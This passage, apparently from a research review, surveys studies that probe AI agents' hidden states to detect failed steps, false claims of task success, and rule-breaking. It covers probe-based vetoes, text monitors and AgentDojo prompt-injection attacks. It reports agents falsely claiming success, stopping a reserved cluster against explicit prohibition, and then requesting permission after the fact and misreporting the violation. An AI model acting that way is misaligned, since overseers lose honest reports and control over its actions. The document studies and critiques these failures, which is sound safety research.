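Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues conclude that the observation is present by mid-depth and that the record becomes dominant in the last layers. The percentages support the claim about timing, but they are shares of each input's own effect, so they don't show which input matters more at a given layer. On phones, the average observation effect for decider-12b is 0.21, and 66% of that is about 0.14. The record effect is 1.10, and 42% of that is about 0.46. This suggests that the record already has more influence than the observation at layer 32, but the estimate is rough because the patching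 experiment used only pairs that differed by more than 0.2, while the averages cover all pairs.

The observation also persists in the later layers, though the record seems to outweigh it. In decider-12b, the share restored rises to between 87% and 95% by layer 42.

Patching at the answer position can't show how information from the record gets there. To find out, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues deleted the record's tokens partway through decider-4b's computation. In ALFWorld, the model normally commits after 59% of failed steps, counting those with and without a false claim. Deleting the record's tokens from layer 12 onward cut this to 26%, but deleting them from layer 20 onward changed nothing. By layer 20, the information has probably spread to later tokens, such as those of the question and the options, and can reach the answer position from them in the last layers.

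On a set of synthetic examples, steering the hidden state at the answer position raised the model's accuracy on unfinished tasks with a false claim from 0.48 to at most 0.70. A probe that read the hidden state in the middle layers did better, reaching 0.89.

### Using the probe as a veto

If the middle layers encode the failure, a program can read it there and block the model's decision. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built EviGate to do this. When the model chooses to commit but the probe's estimate that the last step worked is below a threshold, the agent takes the best of the other options. The probe reads a hidden state that the model computes anyway, so EviGate added at most 2% to the time per decision.

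The veto was far from perfect on the real phone screens. Without the veto, decider-4b committed after 78% of failed steps on one subset. The veto cut this to 25%, but it also blocked 27% of commitments after steps that had worked.

Blocking a bad decision helps only if the agent then does something better, so they also tested complete agents, with decider-4b choosing the actions. In ALFWorld and WebShop, they made actions fail silently 30% of the time. The phone agent ran in a text simulator, where the decisive tap failed 40% of the time on the first attempt. The table gives the share of tasks completed. The random vetoes blocked commitments about as often as EviGate did.

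| Condition | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 77.2% | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| Random vetoes | 77.6% | 58.2% | 4.5% |
| Asking the model whether the step worked | 83.2% | 61.2% | 7.0% |
| EviGate, fitted on the offline versions | – | 58.2% | 2.5% |
| EviGate, fitted on states like the agent's own | 82.4% | 61.2% | 13.5% |

In ALFWorld, most of the gain had little to do with the probe. Random vetoes raised success almost as much, and the 3.0-point difference has a confidence interval that includes zero. About 80% of the decisions the veto could block came after a real failure, so retrying was nearly always right. A program that searched for "Nothing happens." could have detected the failures just as well.

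WebShop gives the best evidence that the probe helps, because random vetoes made the agent worse and asking the model didn't help either. With EviGate, the agent made the correct purchase in 27 of 200 tasks, compared with 17 without it. It made 46 purchases instead of 78, so the share that were correct rose from 22% to 59%. But many vetoed attempts ended without a purchase, and the agent often kept browsing the site when it should have selected the missing option.

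The WebShop probe also helped choose among finished attempts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each of 50 shopping goals and used the probe to pick one attempt that had ended in a purchase. The probe picked a successful attempt for 40% of the goals, compared with 28% when the decision model judged the purchases itself. At least one attempt had succeeded for 44% of the goals.

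All these gains depend on fitting the probe to the right data. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues fitted it on the offline versions, it vetoed 95% of purchases in WebShop, and the agent succeeded less often than it did with no veto. The live agent wrote a thought at every step and visited pages in a different order, so its inputs differed from those in the probe's training set. Fitting the probe on 480 states from the agent's own runs on other goals solved the problem. In ALFWorld, 148 states were enough.

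Aghzal and colleagues found a similar weakness in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites, where nobody injected the failures. In 32.6% of its actions, the model named an element that was not in the list of available actions. A probe on the hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of them and broke 7% of valid actions, but steering lost much of this effect after a small change to the action list's format. The probe's ability to predict the errors doesn't mean that the hidden states encoded the named element as missing.

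### Training the model to use the observation

Fine-tuning changes the model's output directly. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained decider-4b on the five versions, rewarding it for committing only when the step had worked. They trained a small set of added weights, about 0.8% of the model's size. The table shows how often each trained model still committed after a claimed failure, on apps, games and goals outside the training data.

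| Test setting | Before training | Trained on phones only | 1,000 states from each setting | All 2,755 phone states plus 1,000 from each other setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 91% | 47% | 89% | 47% |
| ALFWorld | 90% | 91% | 0% | 0.3% |
| WebShop | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Training on phones made the screen matter much more in that setting. The observation effect rose from 0.02 to 1.34, and the claim effect fell from 0.74 to 0.08. The model seems to have learned what failure looks like on a phone screen. It didn't learn a general rule to prefer observations over records, since the training made no difference to commitments in the other settings.

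After this training, the model's own output separated successful from failed phone steps with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the original probe. If training had only connected the output to the information that the probe reads, we would expect a score closer to the probe's. Either the linear probe had missed some usable information, or training taught the model to extract more from the screen. If the latter is true, the model originally failed partly because it didn't extract enough from the screen. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested the trained models only offline, so we don't know whether they would complete more tasks.

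### Larger models and other kinds of failure

The largest model that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues probed has 12 billion parameters. They also staged the failures, so their results can't show how many of the false successes common among agents start this way.

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested larger models without reading their hidden states. They gave 17 fast systems and the reasoning model GPT-6.1 the same situations from simulated environments, customer service and coding. For each situation, they asked what the next action should be and, separately, asked factual questions such as whether the last action had succeeded. In the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

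This is less striking than it sounds, because those systems answered every question correctly in 83% to 94% of all situations. They acted wrongly in 10% to 21% of the situations where they had the facts right and in 30% to 38% of those where they had a fact wrong, so misreading a situation still makes a wrong action more likely. In the text game TextWorld, 96% of GPT-6.1's apparent errors with the facts right were optimal moves that the answer key had left out.

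The questions may also have missed a fact that mattered, so Li and colleagues built situations in which four facts and an ordered list of rules fully determine the right action. Jev answered questions about these facts almost perfectly. Given only the facts and the rules, it also chose the right action every time. But when it had to find the facts in the agent's history and apply the rules in one pass, it was right only 79% of the time. Adding its earlier answers to the input raised this to 97%.

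This is good evidence that the model failed to use information it had, since it could do each part separately. The same weakness appears in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), where Jev had to put a clean butter knife in a drawer but preferred going to the drawer before washing the knife. But GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, was right 93% of the time in Li and colleagues' test. It had all four rule facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so most of the errors came from misreading.

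Agents built on ordinary language models also miss tool failures that produce no error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, made tools fail once during multi-step tasks and checked whether six models treated the result as a problem. The models did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. Telling two of the models to check each result made no clear difference.

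*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise found that almost all the variation in its results came from whether the tool signalled its failure. But these tests differ from the Wi-Fi case, where the screen was right and the record was wrong. In Kraishan's quiet failures, the tool's answer was wrong, and the agent had to spot this from the context. An agent that missed the error may have had no correct assessment to act on.

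*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026), another study of ALFWorld, attributes the failure to the assessment itself. The researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed, such as an agent that kept searching for a knife after seeing one. They added a yes-or-no question about the observed fact and compared the model's scores for the two answers. On average, the wrong answer scored higher both before and after the observation. The agents succeeded more often when the prompt included a correct description of the situation. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents failed to update their beliefs, in which case the agents' actions matched their assessments.

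However, they chose cases in which the agent had already ignored the observation in writing, and they used the model's answers to measure its beliefs. In Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' WebShop test, decider-4b's answers to a direct question were barely better than chance (balanced accuracy 0.52), while the probe separated the same cases perfectly. The agents that kept searching for the knife may also have encoded its location in their hidden states, which their answers alone can't rule out.

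## Whether the whole task will succeed

The next screen usually gives some evidence of whether a single step worked, but there may be no such evidence of whether the whole task succeeded. An airline agent can tell a customer that it has changed a booking and refunded $686 when the database has no record of either, and the customer may not find out until weeks later.

### How often agents report false success

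Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success on two benchmarks. The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and checks the final state of the environment. Of 9,876 runs by eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" counted as honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were classed as ambiguous. Human labels agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

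| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a claim of success is wrong. If the agents also claimed success in all 8,146 runs that succeeded, the 616 false claims would be about 7% of all claims of success.

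In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also operate the phone and check its state. Advani suggests that a second party who can check may reduce false success, but cautions that the evidence comes from only one domain, with 15 cases. False success also varied widely between models, making up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often argued that an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

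The second benchmark, AppWorld, covers personal apps such as email, payments and music. Agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. They wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a status. The figure depends heavily on which runs count. Advani left out two agent designs that always write "success", which would have raised the figure, and 3,120 runs that ended without a status, which would have lowered it. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, the agent declared the task complete in 58.3% of failed runs and ran out of steps in the rest.

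### Why model judges miss it

Developers often use a second language model to read the record of a run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five judge models with five prompts on tau2-bench, and none separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65. Giving some of the judges the full task specification didn't help.

Advani attributes the judges' poor performance to their trust in confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated completeness 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. This trust is probably part of the problem, but the judges also did badly when Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the customer's requests and the tool outputs. The best judge then scored 0.605. Judges may also find it hard to work out from a list of tool calls what the database should contain.

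The judges' best AUROC on AppWorld, 0.54, is very weak evidence about how well they judge completion, because Advani compared false successes with honest failures. Both kinds of run had failed, so a perfect judge of completion would rate them the same and score 0.5.

A simple classifier that counted words in the agent's closing message did much better on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of about 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks outside its training set. It had an advantage over the judges because it learned from labelled runs in the same domains. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7.

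### Reports of success without progress

The agents in *Done, But Not Sure* see only camera images and get no signal that an action has worked. For each of ten models, between 65% and 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Behaviour alone can't show whether these agents misjudged the task or used the report as a default way to exit.

In another experiment in the same paper, the environment told the agent after each action whether an object was out of reach or its path was blocked. If agents made false reports only as a default way to end an episode, this information shouldn't affect those reports much. The share of episodes ending in a false report fell by 23 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, but by only 3.6 points for GPT-5.4. Claude may therefore have misjudged its progress in some of these episodes. But its episodes also grew from 6.8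 to 10.8 steps on average, and more of them ended without any report, so the feedback may just have given it a reason to keep going. Its success rate rose by only 0.9 points.

An agent's written reasoning gives a little more information. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), language models labelled 1,122 runs that contained a mistake. The agent's reasoning never flagged the error in 38.5% of these runs, and the agent kept acting without correcting it in 72.6%. So in at least 34% of the runs, the agent flagged an error but didn't correct it. Some of those agents may have ignored what they wrote, and others may have tried to fix the error and failed.

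### What a coding agent's hidden states encode

Hidden states could help separate these explanations if they encode whether the work has succeeded. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, looked for this in 22,714 runs by two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. The models edited real codebases to solve 1,231 tasks from the benchmarks SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro, with up to ten runs per task. After every edit, the researchers checked whether the code:

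- parsed or compiled;
- passed all the benchmark's tests;
- failed fewer tests than at the start;
- broke a test that had passed at the start.

All hidden states between consecutive edits got the same labels. The best linear probe for passing all the tests reached an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen3.6 and 0.73 for Laguna. The signal was generally strongest in the middle layers.

Silva and colleagues then trained probes to predict the state of the code a given number of steps ahead. The table gives approximate AUROCs for Laguna at the best layer, on runs of at least 50 steps.

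| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

One study concludes that coding agents anticipate the programs they will write, up to roughly 25 steps ahead. The evidence is weak. The median run has 52 steps but only two edits, so the code is often unchanged 25 steps later. In those cases, a probe that reads only the current state would also predict the future one. To show anticipation, the probe would have to succeed when an edit in between changes the label it predicts.

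Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, no task appeared in both training and test data, and the probes for passing tests kept an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.78 when applied to the other benchmark. These controls don't rule out the possibility that a probe detects the stage of the run. The tests fail at the start of every task by design, so every hidden state before the first edit is labeled "not correct", and a probe can beat chance just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. Agents also run tests and read the results, and a comparison with a text classifier would show how much of the score comes from lines such as "2 failed". The researchers don't claim that the agent uses the information the probes detect.

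*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compares probes with signals from a model's output. Three coding models attempted Bash, SQL and Python tasks in at most ten turns. The main probe averaged the final-layer hidden states at the end of each action and predicted whether the run would succeed. Another method used 28 measures of how the hidden state changed during the run. The best output-based method used 48 features of the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens.

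| Model and tasks | Token probabilities | Movement of hidden states | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
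| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The action probe beat the token probabilities in eight of the nine rows. Mammen and colleagues left the final "submit" command out of the average, so the probe couldn't score well by recognising it, and they fitted every part of the method on training data only. But token probabilities leave out the content of the commands and the replies. If failed runs contain the same error message five times, the hidden states will probably reflect that, but so would a simple count of error messages.

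### Predicting failure from the first rounds

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes to stop failing runs early. They tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes, and WebShop, a simulated shop. A probe read the hidden state at the end of the agent's action in each of the first six rounds, and the program stopped the run if the predicted chance of failure exceeded a threshold. They set the thresholds so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded could continue. This cut the number of generated tokens by up to 60.2% on TextCraft and up to 54.9% on WebShop.

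For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the probe predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.86 after a single round. Ruan and colleagues compared the probes with a behavioural model that used token probabilities, lengths and a count of past error messages. The behavioural model was consistently weaker, and adding its features to the probe didn't help. But in the first round there are no past errors to count, and the behavioural model's inputs don't include the task description. The hidden state reflects both the description and the action, so the probe might only be detecting that a recipe is difficult.

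Task difficulty explains some of the other results less well. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the AUROC rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third. The model had read the request before the first round, so much of this increase probably comes from what happened during the run. This could still include search results that made the task look hard, or repeated invalid actions. The set of runs still in progress also changes from round to round.

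*Goal-Drift Probes* reports even higher scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, where linear probes predicted failure three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989. The score stayed at 0.939 or above after the researchers removed everything about the step number that a linear method could find, and it averaged 0.99 on types of task not in the training data. On freshly collected runs it fell to between 0.88 and 0.91, so part of the original score may depend on details of the original data collection.

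The control for step number addresses the simplest version of the worry about the stage of the run, but it doesn't account for loops. A failing ALFWorld agent may repeat a command that does nothing, and a probe that detects the repetition would predict failure well at any step. Holding out types of task doesn't fully control for difficulty either, because some tasks within a new type will be harder than others and may share signs of difficulty with the types used in training. The task the agent was doing could also be predicted from the same hidden states, with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%.

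### The task-difficulty objection

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how far difficulty alone can go. Their example uses two coding tasks, each with ten runs by the same agent. The agent solved the easy task nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9, without looking at the run. There are ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs:

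| Pair | Number | Order of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the hard task, success on the easy one | 81 | right |
| Failure on the easy task, success on the hard one | 1 | wrong |
| Failure and success on the same task | 18 | tied |

Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Among runs of the same task, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 because they all have the same score.

With hundreds of tasks, same-task pairs almost vanish. If w is their share of all pairs, then

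pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC across tasks

In the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, w was below 0.07%, so the pooled score gives almost no information about individual runs. Where a dataset includes several models, they count each combination of model and task separately. The next table compares the two scores for a predictor that reads the text and behaviour of a coding agent, on a dataset of 80,036 runs. The last row shows a predictor that uses only the failure rate of the same model's other runs on the task.

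| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| After 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| After 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Past failure rate only | 0.95 | 0.50 |

They then returned to Silva and colleagues' SWE-Bench-Verified runs and trained new linear probes to predict the final outcome from the hidden states after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Within tasks, the probes were at chance, with an average AUROC of 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen3.6. The hidden states did encode the length of the run and which codebase the agent was working on, the latter with an AUROC of up to 1.00. For Laguna, a baseline using only the turn count and the position in the text had a higher pooled AUROC than the probes at all four points, although it was also at chance within tasks.

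This is good evidence that early probes mostly detect information about the task, at least for these two models. It doesn't overturn Silva and colleagues' main result, because they decoded the state of the current code throughout the run, while the new probes predicted the final outcome from the run's first turns. Nobody seems to have run the within-task version of the original test. The new result for Laguna may also apply mainly to short runs, because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues excluded runs of more than 16,000 tokens to save memory, and the median in the full dataset is about 36,000. Even for the runs they kept, their data could rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more but not a weaker signal.

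Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same pattern in written reasoning on maths problems. A probe on the hidden states near the start of an answer predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.849 pooled across problems but only 0.496 within problems. Bulut also points out that a dataset with one run per problem has no runs of the same problem to compare, so a pooled score can't show that a probe has learned anything about the run itself. Mammen and colleagues ran each model once per task, so this applies to their results, and their probes may have picked up task difficulty instead. According to *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes on hidden states from before a model starts its answer can predict both whether the model will succeed and how difficult the question is for people.

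Ruan and colleagues studied small models, and their probes may have picked up more than task difficulty. In a separate dataset with 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures were easier to predict among runs of the same task for weaker models. This within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Ruan and colleagues ran each task four or eight times, so they could calculate within-task scores from their existing data. Whether the probes detect more than difficulty may matter less for saving tokens, because it is reasonable to stop a task that an agent nearly always fails.

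Identifying a gap between an agent's assessment and its actions requires distinguishing a task's difficulty from the failure of a particular run. An estimate that a task is hard would be roughly the same whether a run succeeds or fails. If an agent falsely reports success and a probe detects only that the task is hard, the probe hasn't shown that the hidden states encoded the failure of that run.

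Labelling individual steps could help separate predictions of success from task difficulty. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) studied a Llama-2-7B agent trained for ALFWorld and for ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. They let the agent continue to the end several times from each step of a run, and used the resulting rewards to label the step as succeeding or failing. In one run, the agent sensibly searched the shelves for a toilet roll, then tried to use a drawer that didn't exist. The task's difficulty stays the same throughout the run, so it can't explain a label that changes at that point. Linear probes distinguished succeeding from failing steps with high accuracy, but hard tasks contain more failing steps, so some of that accuracy could still come from detecting difficulty.

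Kaur and colleagues also steered the agent towards the "success" direction, and its performance improved in a preliminary test. This suggests that the direction affects behaviour, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the agent assesses its own success.

### Comparing the probe with the agent's claim

A researcher could test whether an agent's hidden states contradict its final report by training a probe to predict the outcomes of whole runs, applying it just before the report, and comparing its prediction with the agent's claim. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made this comparison for single steps, but few researchers have made it for whole tasks.

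*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an agent's internal states predict the success of a whole task. It gave three models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, tasks that depended on missing files or unavailable downloads, along with similar tasks in which every tool worked. In 940 of 3,210 runs, the final report claimed a success that the agent hadn't achieved. In a typical case, the agent couldn't open a file, used another source and didn't mention the switch. A probe that combined hidden states from the first step, the last few steps and the moment just before the report predicted false reports better than the best model judge, by 0.086 AUROC on average. It also worked on types of task outside its training data.

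However, the probe learned to predict false reports rather than failure. Real successes and honest admissions of failure shared the same label in its training data. The probe could therefore score well by detecting that a file was missing and that the model was about to claim success. This would be useful for catching false reports, but it would not show whether the model's hidden states encoded the task as failed. Xu and colleagues could test this by training a second probe on success and failure alone, then applying it to the 940 false reports.

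When the probe predicted a high risk, the researchers also prompted the agent to check its claims against the history of the run, which reduced false reports by 40.6% on average. This suggests that in many cases the history contained enough information for an accurate report. The agent may have already encoded the failure without using that information in its report, or it may have recognized the failure only when prompted.

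The data for a more direct test may already exist. In the public dataset from Silva and colleagues, Laguna had both successful and failed runs on 203 of the 500 SWE-Bench-Verified tasks, and Qwen3.6 on 174. Researchers could select the runs that end with a claim of success, then check whether a probe separates the true claims from the false ones within each task. They would also need to run a text classifier on the messages that make those claims, since Advani's word counts did fairly well at this without access to hidden states.

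## Intent to break a rule or cheat

Just before an agent breaks a rule, its hidden states may encode both that the action is forbidden and that the agent is about to take it. Only the first conflicts with the action, so a probe that predicts a violation doesn't by itself reveal a gap between the agent's internal assessment and its actions.

To probe for permission, a researcher labels each hidden state by whether the action is allowed, regardless of what the agent does. To probe for intent, the researcher compares cases with the same permission and labels them by what the agent does next. If the agent takes the action in every forbidden task and never takes it in an allowed one, the two sets of labels coincide, and a probe with a perfect score could be detecting either permission or intent.

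### Tasks that differ in one fact

The study by Fayyazi and colleagues uses 24 task templates, covering data exports, access grants, backups and similar work. In one of them, the finance department wants a monthly cloud bill cut from $8,240 to below $5,000, and stopping a development cluster would save $3,400. When the agent looks up the cluster, it reads that another team has reserved it for a customer demo and that stopping it is not allowed. In the authorised version, that fact is changed so that the agent may stop the cluster. The instructions, tools and sampling seed are the same in both versions. The tools are simulated and enforce no rules, so the stop command works in both versions.

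Violations are harder to tell apart from the authorised version than from the agent's other actions, because the same command to stop a cluster appears in both. If a probe only had to separate violations from actions such as reading a cost report, it could succeed by recognising that command. Fayyazi and colleagues also had to disguise the sampling seeds after finding that probes could decode plain ones from the activations.

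The tested agents ran on four open-weight models: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and gpt-oss-20b. The agents usually obeyed the deciding fact after reading it. Gemma-4 took the forbidden action in 13% of episodes, gpt-oss in 5%, Muse in 3% and Qwen3.8 in 2%.

### From the deciding fact to the action

The table shows how well three methods predicted violations on new scenarios, measured by AUROC. The text classifier uses word counts, and the text monitor is Qwen3.8-27B, which reads the agent's history and reasoning without training on the task.

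| Moment and comparison | Probe | Text classifier | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the deciding fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Two actions before the violation | 0.660 | 0.714 | – |
| One action before the violation | 0.756 | 0.778 | – |
| Just before the tool call, against other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Just before the tool call, against the same action when authorised | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
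| Just before the tool call, against both | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

The first row comes closest to a test of intent. It includes only episodes in which the fact forbids the action and the agent hasn't yet written anything about what it will do. Because the action is forbidden in every episode, the probe can't score better by decoding the prohibition. The probe scored 0.580, which is better than both text methods but still a weak signal. When the violation was the agent's next action, the probe scored 0.73 and the text monitor 0.76.

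A probe can score low at this point without having missed anything, because the agents sample their output and the same hidden state can lead to a violation in one run and compliance in another. Fayyazi and colleagues found many such states and used them to build their steering vectors. If every agent had a 13% chance of breaking the rule at that moment, a probe that decoded this chance perfectly would still have an AUROC of 0.5.

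Just before the tool call, the probe and the text methods both predict violations well. By then the agent has written its reasoning for the turn, which often includes its plan. The text monitor beat the probe by 0.022 on the smaller set of cases that the monitor scored. The probe's success at this point therefore doesn't show that the hidden states contain a plan that is missing from the text.

The probe doesn't need a single signal for "about to break a rule" to score well on both comparisons. Suppose the hidden states separately encode that stopping the cluster is forbidden and that the agent is about to stop it. A linear probe can simply add the two:

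| Situation | Forbidden | About to stop it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to stop the cluster, not allowed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| About to stop the cluster, allowed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| About to read a file, stopping not allowed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| About to read a file, stopping allowed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 1.5 picks out only the violation. This would still be evidence of a gap between assessment and action, because the hidden states would represent the prohibition while the agent violated it. But the "forbidden" part might represent only the words on the screen, such as "stop allowed: no", without any conclusion about what the agent may do.

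In episodes restarted just before a violation, steering the agent whenever the probe flagged a proposed action reduced the share of episodes with a violation. The share fell from 68% to 15% for Gemma-4, from 41% to 5% for Qwen3.8, from 38% to 17% for Muse and from 77% to 63% for gpt-oss. Steering regardless of the probe's score blocked far more authorised work in Gemma-4 and Qwen3.8, which suggests that the score tracks the violating action. However, using the text monitor to decide when to steer prevented about as many violations at that turn.

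### Did the agent know?

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the probe detects the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. But an informed violation, as defined earlier, shows only that the agent had read the deciding fact, not that its hidden states encoded it.

A separate probe tested whether they did at the moment of the violation. The table compares the probe's success rate with how often the agents' written reasoning mentioned permission at all and how often it included a phrase such as "not allowed" or "violates".

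| Model | Fact decoded at the violation | Reasoning mentions permission | Reasoning flags a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

It seems fair to say that Muse knew it was breaking a rule. In the cloud-bill task, it repeated in its reasoning that it was not allowed to stop the cluster and that it needed permission, and then it stopped the cluster. A few steps later it wrote, "We stopped without permission, which violates policy."

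The case for gpt-oss is much weaker. The probe that predicts violations flagged at least 84% of them in every model, including gpt-oss, but the fact that makes the action unauthorised was decodable in only 3% of gpt-oss's violations. We would expect a far higher figure if the violation probe were detecting a belief that the action is unauthorised. Either the probe for the fact works badly on this model, or the violation probe relies on something other than that belief.

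The transcripts suggest this could happen when a model encodes who owns a token but not that using it is forbidden. In another task, gpt-oss needed an access token to export sales figures and found one marked as a colleague's personal token, not to be shared. Its reasoning identified the token's owner but never mentioned the rule against using other people's credentials.

In a separate test, a probe on gpt-oss's hidden states detected the agent's informed violations with an AUROC of 0.78, barely above the 0.76 of a placebo control. A probe on Qwen3.8's hidden states reached 0.86 when Qwen3.8 read gpt-oss's transcripts. The transcripts contained enough information to recognise the violations, so gpt-oss may not have concluded that its actions were forbidden.

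Agents also seem to obey prohibitions more reliably when these are spelled out. Fayyazi and colleagues had three of the models continue other agents' customer-service transcripts from just before a forbidden change to a booking. gpt-oss made the change in 40% of 99 cases, Gemma-4 in 15% and Qwen3.8 in 6%. When the transcript also included a question about that exact change and the answer that it was not allowed, gpt-oss and Gemma-4 never made it, and Qwen3.8 made it in one of the 99 cases. Some of the informed violations in the original tasks may therefore have occurred because the model failed to connect a fact with a rule. This explanation doesn't fit Muse's cluster, where the prohibition was explicit, and Muse was not part of this test.

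### When the agent takes a forged instruction for a real one

AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, hides instructions in the results that tools return. Fayyazi and colleagues used an attack in which the hidden text is written as if it came from the user. They set their original probe to flag 10% of normal actions, but it flagged only 7% of the actions that gpt-oss took on an attacker's instructions. It flagged 9% of such actions by Gemma-4, which they had told to ignore instructions in tool results.

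They attribute this to the agents mistaking the instruction for the user's own and so treating the action as authorised. gpt-oss gave a reason for doubt in its reasoning before only 2% of these actions. If they are right, the probe tracks the model's judgment of whether an action is permitted, even when that judgment is wrong.

The probe's failure to fire isn't strong evidence that the forged instruction made the attacker's action seem more authorised, since a probe that didn't work on the new benchmark would also fail to fire. Among calls to the same tool, the attacker's actions did score lower than normal ones, with AUROCs of 0.28 for gpt-oss and 0.23 for Gemma-4. We would expect lower scores if the forged instruction had this effect, but the result for Gemma-4 was not statistically significant.

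Fayyazi and colleagues then fitted a new probe on 29 of the benchmark's tasks. It separated the attacker's actions from other calls to the same tool with an AUROC of 0.92 for Gemma-4 and 0.94 for gpt-oss. It also distinguished following a hidden instruction from only reading one. If the agents believed these actions were authorised, the new probe can't be detecting a belief that they were forbidden. It may instead detect the instruction's source or the kind of action requested, although it still worked on kinds of attack absent from its training data.

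### False accounts of a violation

After breaking a rule, agents sometimes asked for permission as if they hadn't yet acted. Muse stopped the cluster and then asked whether it could. When the request was refused, Muse reported that it couldn't meet the target because the owner had denied the stop. In new episodes from three models, 70% of reports that followed such a late request were false, compared with 8% of reports on other informed violations.

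Part of this contrast comes from differences between the models. Muse often makes late requests, and it misreports about 70% of its violations whether or not it has made a late request. In the pooled figures, a false report was almost nine times as likely after a late request, but only 2.8 times as likely among episodes with the same model and task template.

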